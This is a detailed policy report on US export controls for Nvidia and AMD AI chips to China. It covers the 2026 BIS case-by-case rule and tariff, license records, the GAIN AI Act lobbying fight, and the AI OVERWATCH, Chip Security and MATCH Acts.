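BIS bases the volume limit on every unit of a product that American customers have received since it went on sale. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the limit would permit just under one million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They also note that American data centers are retiring their H200s. Retired chips still count toward the total, so replacing them does not lower the limit.

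The laboratory that tests each shipment chooses its own sample and may have no financial interest in the exporter or the buyer. It checks that the chip's speed, memory and links match the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for each exporter that uses it until that exporter finds another. These tests would catch an exporter that shipped a stronger chip than it had declared, but they don't provide any information about the customer.

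For that, BIS depends mostly on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter. The exporter has to pass on:

- how the buyer screens its own customers and physically protects the chips;
- a list of the remote users it expects in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or owned by companies based there;
- if the buyer rents out computing power, confirmation that it will not give the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

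BIS says it will routinely check these statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It can begin reviewing an application without the certification if the exporter promises to supply it before shipping. Tang and Tran doubt that any of this can be enforced once the chips are in China, where a buyer can move them, a shell company can hide who owns them, and commercial firms often work with the military.

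The rule includes no provision that only safety advocates would have sought. It does not require Chinese labs to test models trained on H200s for dangerous abilities or to publish a safety policy, although BIS had already attached conditions on model weights to the same licenses. The restriction on who receives the weights guards against military users but does not address loss of control over AI.

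### How the government collects its 25 percent

Trump announced the 25 percent payment as part of the H200 deal, but the BIS rule does not mention it. The government collects it through a separate tariff, which JD Supra describes as an action under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports for national security reasons. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff was introduced alongside the rule and used the same performance thresholds.

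TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and could ship them straight to China, but BIS grants case-by-case review only to exports from the United States and requires the testing to take place there. Nvidia therefore has to bring each chip into the country, where customs charges a tariff of 25 percent of its declared value ($6,250 on a chip declared at $25,000), and then export it. The United States often refunds duties on goods that are later exported, so the arrangement raises money only if the government withholds that refund.

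The detour exists because a direct charge on exports is legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbor charge on exported cargo under that clause, because the charge was based on the value of the goods rather than on government services. The 2018 export control law also bars BIS from charging a fee for considering a license application. The 15 percent arrangement of August 2025 was open to both objections. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published a regulation implementing it, and that the payments might lead to lawsuits.

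A tariff on imports avoids the literal wording of the Constitution's ban on export taxes, but a court could still decide that taxing chips that enter the country only to leave it amounts to taxing exports. Section 232 is also an awkward basis for the tariff, because it is meant for imports that threaten national security, and here the government wants the imports so that it can approve their sale to China.

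These doubts have had little practical effect, partly because the companies best placed to sue want the licenses and might lose their access to China even if they won. The hawks objected to the payment because it gave the Treasury a financial interest in sales that BIS was supposed to judge on security grounds.

### What BIS approved and what Beijing let in

By May 2026, BIS had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that exports had been "minimal".

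Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the license records on November 19 under a power in the 2018 export control law. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in that law's history. The table shows the committee's totals, which include AMD chips, alongside press reports about the H200.

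| Stage | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Companies asked to sell to China | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,868 |
| Held in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Beijing might let companies buy, as of July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large internet companies had each obtained | about 10,000 |

BIS approved about a quarter of what the companies wanted. The approved total is close to the roughly one million H200s that the volume limit was expected to allow, so the limit may have held down approvals, though the records cover more than one product.

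Beijing was much stricter. According to Tang and Tran, it approved imports selectively in early 2026, sometimes only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they were strictly necessary. The Information reported in July that officials would let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of foreign chips for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. This fits the state of Chinese hardware, which is still weak at training. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, which went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

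That condition conflicted with American policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presumed it would deny licenses for chips going to Chinese companies' data centers abroad. On May 31, it reminded exporters of the license requirement, which dates from November 2023, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Hong Kong is the obvious place that suits both governments, because American export rules treat it as part of China while Beijing regulates imports into the mainland separately. This may be why so many chips ended up there.

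AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, puts the stockpile at 600,000 chips. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. At an assumed price of $27,000, that is about 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. The quarter's sales were far larger than any before the summer, but they added only about 3 percent to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If every approved chip had reached Chinese companies, the addition would have been over 30 percent.

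Chinese companies turned the chips down despite wanting them. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export limits, at list prices totaling over $35 billion. If Nvidia fills those orders, they will be worth nearly 15 times its licensed sales in that quarter.

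China hawks and AI safety advocates failed to stop the Trump administration from approving H200 sales to China, but they got much of what they wanted when Beijing restricted imports of the chip to protect Huawei. They cannot count on those restrictions lasting, because the Chinese government could lift them if it decides that supplying its AI labs matters more than Huawei's sales.

### Who received the licenses

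BIS authorized 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba, and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also reports this.

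The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not ban exports, and the January rule uses a separate legal definition of a military user. Some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Even so, the approvals undercut the claim that BIS was keeping the chips away from companies the government associates with the Chinese military.

Smaller buyers raise harder questions about the customer checks. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation which found that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing firm called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. The firm's office was empty, and it had ties to Wise Road, a company on an American blacklist. Exporters must describe a buyer's physical security before shipping, so either the description was of an unused office or the chips were going somewhere else. Mast's committee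 also accuses Nvidia of asking to make some of its sales through possible smuggling fronts. The committee has not shown that these firms smuggled anything, and Mast had a bill to promote.

The records came out too late to affect the approvals, but by November 2026 they let the hawks cite named buyers and exact quantities from the government's own files. The July 2025 letter had no such evidence and relied on a forecast of how China would use the chips.

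### Why Nvidia stopped

On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Politics is one likely cause of the halt. Huang had resigned five days earlier, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* connects the halt with the scrutiny that followed the revelation of his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. BIS had released its remote access rule the day before the halt. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day it halted sales, and interprets the halt as giving up the Chinese business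 before Washington lost patience. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the board's first chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

The other likely cause is that more chips were already waiting than Beijing would admit. If anything like 600,000 were in Hong Kong and Beijing was admitting them in batches of about 10,000 per company, Nvidia had no commercial reason to send more, whether or not Huang stayed. The scandal better explains the timing of the announcement, but the stockpile meant Nvidia had little to lose by making it. If Beijing's limits were the main cause, Huang's return on November 23 will not be enough to restart the shipments.

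## The GAIN AI Act and Nvidia's campaign against "doomers," 2025

In October 2025, two months before Trump approved H200 sales, the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence). The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed it after the administration reopened H20 sales. Hawks, safety groups and two of Nvidia's largest customers supported it, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed.

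### What a seller would have had to certify

The sponsors narrowed the bill during the autumn and introduced the revised text on November 6 as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It applied to data-center chips that already needed a license for export to China, and to any other data-center chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second. The H20's bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so the bill covered it despite its low TPP.

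A company that wanted to sell such a chip to a buyer based in China, or in one of about two dozen other countries under American embargoes, would have had to certify that:

- it had published a notice and given American customers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips, and had given preference to any who took real steps to buy within another 15;
- it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip or a comparable one made with similar production capacity;
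- it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog, or reducing production for Americans, over the next 12 months;
- it was not offering foreigners better prices or terms.

BIS would have had to deny any application without the certification. An application with it would still have gone through the usual license review.

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H20s to Alibaba. It posts a notice, and on the last day of the three-week notice period a startup in Texas asks for 2,000. The startup signs a contract three weeks later, which leaves 8,000 for Alibaba. Nvidia then has to check its other American orders. A university ordered 64 H200s eight months ago, and the normal wait is six months. The H200 uses similar silicon and memory, so it probably counts as comparable, which makes the late order a backlog. Nvidia cannot certify that it has no backlog, and BIS has to refuse the export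 of all 8,000 chips until the university has its 64. If the university had waited only four months, its order would not count as a backlog, but Nvidia would still need to expect no late American orders for a year.

The bill set no minimum size for a backlog, so the backlog condition mattered more than the right of first refusal. While chips were scarce, the condition could have worked almost as a ban. Sellers also had to consider what they had told investors, and Jensen Huang had told them in August that the H100 and H200 were sold out.

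The law's strictness would have depended partly on BIS, which was to write the detailed regulations, including guidance on what created a backlog. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales also required exporters to certify that American customers would not wait longer as a result, but BIS still approved nearly 880,000 chips. An agency that favored the sales might have interpreted the GAIN AI Act loosely too, though a statute would have left it less discretion than a rule.

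The revised bill also helped cloud companies by letting BIS designate an American company as a "trusted United States person", which could send chips to its own data centers in most countries without the usual licenses. The company would need good security, annual audits, no more than 10 percent ownership from countries of concern, and at least half of its computing power in the United States. This status resembled the universal status in the diffusion rule but lacked the limit of 7 percent in any one country, so a trusted company could have put a very large share of its chips in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh unless BIS added its own limit. Safety advocates who were wary of big data centers in the Gulf were therefore backing a bill that would have made those data centers easier to build.

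### Were American buyers going without chips?

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Oren Cass of American Compass argued for the bill in a September 9 letter to senators (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). They wrote that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips had been booked up for about 12 months, and that some analysts expected packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, to remain a bottleneck through 2028. Chips for China used the same packaging lines and memory, so they would lengthen the wait. They added that if Nvidia was right that there was no shortage, it could fill its American orders and then sell to China as before.

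Gregory Allen made a stronger claim about supply in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. He said that customers had wanted more Nvidia chips than TSMC could make since 2022, so every chip sold to China would have left one fewer for buyers elsewhere, mostly in the United States.

Nvidia replied that H20 sales had no effect on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, said this made little sense, because the same factories could make Blackwell chips from the same components. Huang's "sold out" remark also weakened Nvidia's case, though the company later said he meant chips rented through the cloud. The analyst Paul Triolo thought the long waits might simply reflect the time it takes to make an advanced chip.

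Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that the real shortage was of electricity. It quoted Amazon's chief executive, who thought the bottleneck was perhaps power, and Microsoft's finance chief, who said her company had been short of space or power rather than chips. Both companies supported the bill, but given those statements, their support is weak evidence that they needed its protection. The exemption for trusted companies better explains their support. Allen's argument requires only that some American company be waiting for chips it could use, which was probably true in 2025.

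### Whether the bill would have hurt chipmakers

Allen works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which also published one of the main attacks on the bill, *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell. Howell called the bill protectionist because it would ration chips that Chinese customers were otherwise allowed to buy. He also argued that licensing paperwork would delay deliveries to everyone, and that American chipmakers would lose the foreign revenue, capital and partners that support their research.

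He was right about the protectionism. If no American wanted a batch of H200s, nothing in the certification would have stopped it from going to China, which is odd for a national security law. His claim about lost revenue is weaker. In a shortage, Nvidia could sell the chips to Americans and lose only whatever extra Chinese buyers would have paid. With no shortage, it could certify and export. Nvidia would be seriously harmed only if it had chips to spare and still couldn't certify.

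The bill's wording made that possible, as the university's 64 late chips show. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, had warned congressional leaders in a letter that any American could halt exports indefinitely just by showing interest in the chips, and that ordinary production times might count as a backlog (Neuffer, 2025). He also objected that the bill covered gaming chips, extended license requirements to more than 140 new countries, and forced companies to publish confidential prices.

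These were fair criticisms of the September text. That version, preserved in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), required a public notice of the price and quantity of each sale and did not define a backlog. The November version dropped gaming chips and the worldwide license requirement, protected customers' names and prices, and counted only documented orders that were late by normal commercial standards. Brookings had two objections that the revisions did not resolve. It thought "normal" was too vague, since a regulator could later call an honest but mistaken forecast unreasonable, and it expected Chinese customers to offer less for chips that an American buyer could take at the last minute.

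ITI (2025), a technology trade group with 80 member companies, made the more practical objection that BIS did not have enough people to run its existing system. The agency's staff losses that year support this. But a longer delay at BIS would have bothered the bill's supporters less than it would have bothered Nvidia, since the licenses in question were mostly for China.

### Who backed the bill

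Banks promoted the measure to Trump's supporters as an "America First" amendment. He defended it on *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, saying he didn't know how anybody could be against it. The November bill had three Republican sponsors, Banks, Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick, and three Democratic sponsors, Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons. A week earlier, John Moolenaar and his Democratic colleague Raja Krishnamoorthi had introduced a close copy in the House, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

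ARI promoted the bill from the day it appeared in the Senate's defense package. On October 31, the day after Trump met Xi in South Korea, the group announced the letter from national security experts to congressional leaders. The signatories MacKenzie named were:

- Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser;
- David Feith, whom the White House had fired from the National Security Council (NSC) in April;
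- Chris McGuire, who had been a deputy senior director at the NSC under Biden;
- Stewart Baker, a former assistant secretary of homeland security;
- Oren Cass;
- Brad Carson, whom ARI listed by his Pentagon posts as well as quoting him as its president.

Carson was the only one of the six who ran a safety group. In the announcement he argued that if the country wanted American labs to develop the best AI, they should get the chips first. He did not mention the danger of losing control of AI.

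AI companies were slower to speak. In early October none of the leading developers had issued a formal statement on the bill, and ARI's Chris MacKenzie told Transformer they feared Nvidia would move them to the back of the line. By mid-November Microsoft had publicly endorsed the bill, and officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they supported it, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Anthropic also supported it, while Meta and Google took no position. Anthropic and Amazon had less to fear from Nvidia than most, because Amazon designs its own AI chips and Anthropic uses them.

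In *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (2025), Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser at the American Enterprise Institute, made the conservative case for this coalition's bill. He argued that the trusted-company exemption would speed up the exports the administration wanted, and that Chinese buyers should be last in line for a scarce product. His reading explains why cloud companies and hawks could support the same text, and shows how little of that text came from worries about dangerous AI.

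### "Doomer science fiction"

Nvidia had up to $50 billion in possible Chinese sales at stake over the following year, according to an estimate in The New York Times (2025). The newspaper reported on September 9 that the company had responded with an unusual lobbying campaign that presented the Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers". "Doomer" is an insult for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. The Times traced its use to disputes in Silicon Valley over effective altruism.

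The best-known phrase from the campaign, "doomer science fiction," described the Biden administration's diffusion rule rather than the GAIN AI Act. In a statement to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025), an Nvidia spokesperson said the rule had been based on such fiction and should not come back, linking the Act to a policy that Republicans already disliked. The spokesperson also accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress" about chip supply of trying to overturn Trump's AI Action Plan.

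Parts of this description were accurate. ARI and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm worked for the bill, Anthropic supported it, and effective altruist money had helped fund ARI. The license exemption drew on the diffusion rule, and the September text would have extended licensing to much of the world. Bloomberg's reporters, who had no reason to repeat Nvidia's attacks, also described a fight between Nvidia and an alliance of China hawks and safety advocates.

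The "doomer" label fit some of the bill's supporters, but Banks was a China hawk with his own reasons for writing it, and neither he nor Cotton belonged to the left. The bill contained no safety tests or limits on AI models, and it would have sent more chips to American labs sooner, which is close to the opposite of what someone hoping to slow AI down would ask for. The claims about supply were not fake news either, since Huang himself had provided the best quotation supporting them.

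The campaign surprised the bill's Republican supporters, the Times reported, and Banks continued to argue that nothing was more America First than keeping chips from the country's enemies. Huang then drew criticism for calling the label "China hawk" unpatriotic and a "badge of shame," according to Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*. After the Senate vote, ARI responded in MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that putting the United States first was a "badge of honor" in the Senate. Cotton and McCormick still signed on to the bill the next month.

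Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was still warning Washington against "science fiction" fears about AI in July 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

### From the Senate vote to the final text

The House passed its defense bill on September 10 without the GAIN AI Act. By then David Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop it too, Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported later that month. But the text was already in a package of amendments from Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, and on October 9 the Senate passed the defense bill with the act included by 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Senators were voting on military policy as a whole, so the margin is little indication of how many of them cared about chips.

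The White House put more effort into the negotiations between the House and Senate. By November 19 its legislative affairs office had joined Sacks, and officials were calling lawmakers such as Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, asking them to oppose the measure. Four people described the calls to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Huang came to Washington on December 3 and met Trump and lawmakers. The same day, Bloomberg reported that the final text left out the bill, in a story Transport Topics carried as *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Huang called the omission wise and said the bill would have done even more harm than the diffusion rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

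White House opposition best explains why congressional negotiators cut the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. The lack of a matching House provision does not fully explain it. The FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology, survived even though it too was in the Senate's defense bill and not the House's, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) pointed out. But the FIGHT China Act also had the backing of Tim Scott, who counted it among his Banking Committee's priorities in the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025). The GAIN AI Act had reached the defense bill without committee review, so it had no chairman with a reason to fight for it.

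The administration said the bill would interfere with its plan to sell American chips around the world and with its recent deals over sales to China. The administration was also deciding whether to allow H200 exports. If the bill had become law, Nvidia would have needed to certify that it had no backlog for a chip Huang had said was sold out. Trump announced the H200 approval on December 8, the day after Scott celebrated the final text.

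The coalition had persuaded prominent Republican senators to oppose the administration's chip policy, a result few safety proposals have achieved, but it had not persuaded the White House. Sacks opposed the bill throughout, and Trump had still not taken a position in mid-November.

### What each side spent on lobbying

Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The totals below for the larger companies come from the same source, and the figure for Anthropic comes from Quartz (2026).

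| Company | Lobbying in 2025 | Position on the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | Against |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | For, in private |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | For |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | For |
| Meta | $26.29 million | None |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10 million | None |

The three supporters together spent about six times as much as Nvidia. That comparison overstates their spending on the bill, because companies do not report how much they spend on each bill, and Amazon and Microsoft lobby on many subjects. The timing of the spending is more informative. By Legis1's count, Nvidia spent $1.9 million on in-house lobbying in the third quarter, when the bill appeared, which was more than it spent in the first half of the year. Quiver Quantitative shows that Nvidia's fourth-quarter filing reported $1.46 million and listed the amendment by number. Anthropic's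 quarterly spending reached $1 million for the first time that summer, and it also named the bill among its issues, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

Nvidia also had help from the trade associations and from AMD, which raised its lobbying spending from $1.1 million to $1.5 million in the third quarter. But nobody on the other side could match Huang's access to Trump, which lobbying totals don't include. Nvidia spent less than Microsoft but won because the White House was already inclined to agree with it.

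Fedasiuk had warned in November that killing the GAIN AI Act would leave the industry facing something worse. Lawmakers were drafting the SAFE Act, which would require the Commerce Department to deny licenses for any chip more powerful than the H20 for at least several months, with no exemption for trusted companies. When the GAIN AI Act was dropped from the defense bill, the hawks in Congress turned to the SAFE Act.

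## The chip bills of 2026 and the Nvidia investigation

On December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump approved H200 sales, Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the administration to notify Congress before allowing AI chip exports to US adversaries. The first draft covered every processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Mast's committee later approved two related bills, the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking machines. By July 2026, all three were in the Senate's package for the annual defense bill. In November, allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive drew far more attention to the bills than they had received before.

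### Which sales Congress could block

The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that the committee approved on January 21, which Khawam describes, sorts chips into two groups. Chips about as strong as the H200 and AMD's MI325X are "covered". Before BIS could license their sale to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, the Commerce Department would have to give the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days' notice, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could use that time to block the sale by joint resolution. Stronger chips, including Blackwell, are "restricted", and Commerce would have to refuse every application for them.

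The formal power to block a sale is weak because Trump could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. The procedure comes from a 1976 law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law, and none has stopped a sale. They have had more influence before the formal notice. The State Department gives the committees an informal review of planned arms sales, usually lasting 20 to 40 days, and generally waits if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects. But this review is the State Department's own custom, and the Commerce Department could decline to adopt it.

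Even so, the notice would give lawmakers information while they could still use it. Mast published the H200 license records only after BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips. With 30 days' warning, his staff could have asked about New Matrix, the firm with the empty office, before Commerce cleared it.

The bill is also meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip just under a limit, as it did with the H20. Any chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, and reaches the "covered" level for TPP or performance density counts as restricted. The table applies the January text to several real and hypothetical chips.

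| Chip | TPP | Treatment for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | Possibly notice to Congress, because of its memory bandwidth |
| H200 | 15,824 | Notice to Congress |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Denial |
| A new chip with half the B200's performance | about 18,000 | Denial |
| A new chip much like the H20 | about 2,400 | At most, notice to Congress |

The weakened Blackwell that Trump considered in August 2025 would therefore be illegal to sell to China, even though it would barely outperform the H200. A new version of the H20 might be legal, because the rule for new chips is based on arithmetic speed and not on memory. Nvidia could design a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, which would be good for inference, and face only a review.

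### How long the Blackwell ban would last

The committee's text fixed the thresholds for at least 24 months. That period would start when the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping America's lead in AI. Afterwards, officials could change the thresholds only if the departments agreed and found that the change would not harm national security. This may be why Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) described a ban of "at least" two years. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that by July senators had shortened the ban to 18 months.

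If the shorter period works the same way, and Trump signs the bill and delivers the strategy in late December, he could not allow Blackwell sales before late June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. Under the two-year version, he would have had less than a month. A given number of Blackwell chips would also matter much less to a Chinese lab by then than today, because the compute behind the best models is growing fourfold a year, which is eightfold in 18 months.

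Trump has already refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mainly keep him from reversing that decision, as he did with the H20.

The January text went further on sales he had already approved. It would have canceled existing licenses and frozen new ones until two weeks after the strategy arrived. It is unclear whether negotiators kept these provisions. If they did, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong may cause an early dispute, because the House Select Committee on China described the bill as covering transfers within a country as well as exports to it.

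The bill also keeps the GAIN AI Act's license exemption for trusted American cloud companies, so safety advocates who worry about large data centers in the Gulf face the same trade-off as in 2025.

Faisal reports that by December the bill also dealt with remote access, in language that Senator Dave McCormick backed. The separate Remote Access Security Act has the same purpose. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters story, says it would give Commerce tools to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. A law could cover the rental itself, while BIS's November rule restricts only the hardware.

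### Finding chips that have left the country

The Chip Security Act would require companies to check where their advanced chips are. Representatives Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House version. As drafted, it allowed three methods: inspections of data centers, written statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls the signals the toughest of the three methods. According to Faisal, under the December terms Commerce would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

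Some methods of checking a chip's location are much more reliable than others. A buyer who plans to smuggle chips will sign a false statement. Inspectors can catch him, but BIS has lost many of its staff. A signal's travel time is harder to fake because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers away. The check therefore proves that the chip is not in China, as long as nobody has extracted the secret key with which it signs its answers. It does not show who is using the chip, so a chip in Singapore rented by a Chinese company would pass.

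The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who is promoting the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." He said that Nvidia never put this in writing. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The announcement supports Foster's account, since Nvidia could hardly promise this if tracking were impossible, but a program that the data center's operator runs may be easier to defeat than a check built into the chip.

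The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report smuggling to the Commerce Department. In *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*, Rocco presents it as a way for BIS to crowdsource intelligence around the world. That would help with the biggest unknown in smuggling estimates, how much investigators miss. The bill has passed the Senate and Mast's committee but is not one of the three that leaders agreed to put in the defense bill.

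ARI also supports the White House's request for another $215 million for BIS. As evidence that the public agrees, it cites a poll in which 75 percent of Americans wanted human judgment in decisions to use lethal force and 76 percent worried about AI surveillance, but neither figure measures support for funding an export agency.

### Machines, allies and repairs

The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and limit the servicing of machines already there. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. If Trump signed the bill in late December, their deadline would fall in late May 2027.

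Lithography machines need spare parts and skilled engineers to keep running, so a ban on servicing could gradually reduce what China's existing factories produce, while a ban on sales only limits how fast China can add to them. Negotiators dropped the outright ban on servicing, and ASML would instead need American permission to service restricted machines in China. That may make the bill easier for the Dutch government to accept, since ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. But the effect would depend on how readily officials grant permission, and the same administration approved most of a million AI chips for China in six months.

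This bill could affect China's computing power for longer than the other two, because the existing limits on ASML's best machines have worked better than those on finished chips. But the Netherlands and Japan could refuse to cooperate, or agree and then enforce the rules loosely.

### The committee vote and the influencers

In the days before the January vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act on social media in very similar words. They included Laura Loomer, who had helped push David Feith out of the White House, and Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager. Several described Mast's bill as a Democratic plan that would let the House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, "greenlight" chip sales to China. Two posts had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". David Sacks replied "Correct" to a post that called the bill an assault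 on the president's authority.

The shared error is good evidence that the influencers copied a common script, but does not show who wrote the script. The website Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid political campaigns, but it did not identify a client. Mast blamed Jensen Huang and his "paid minions". Huang opposed the bill, and Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars, but Khawam notes that the company has not confirmed any connection.

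The campaign, whoever was behind it, did not sway the committee, which voted 42 to 2 to advance the bill. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* identifies the two opponents as Republicans Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky. A third Republican, Darrell Issa, voted present. Warren Davidson of Ohio complained during the meeting that influencers had spread "lies and half-truths" on behalf of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists. The campaign may have had more effect outside the committee. Steve Scalise, who controls which bills reach the House floor, took no position, and supporters eventually sought to pass the measure through the defense bill instead of a separate vote.

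ARI had sent the committee's Republicans a fact sheet answering the attacks. In it, ARI pointed out that China admits it cannot beat the United States in AI without better chips, and that the bill would help Trump's AI Action Plan by speeding up exports to allies. The fact sheet may have reassured some members, but it probably did not change the result, because the margin was 40 votes and the Republicans' own chairman sponsored the bill.

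The administration was less united than Sacks's reply suggested. The committee added a provision that lets the White House extend the bill to more countries, and Mast said the administration had helped him write it.

### Into the defense package

The campaign moved to the Senate in February. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes Dario Amodei lobbying lawmakers while Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren prepared a Senate version with the same two-year ban. Warren called it a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, though the new bill gives Congress a say over sales instead of giving American customers priority. She also planned to join Tom Cotton on a bill to track chips. In March, she and Banks asked the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licenses for China.

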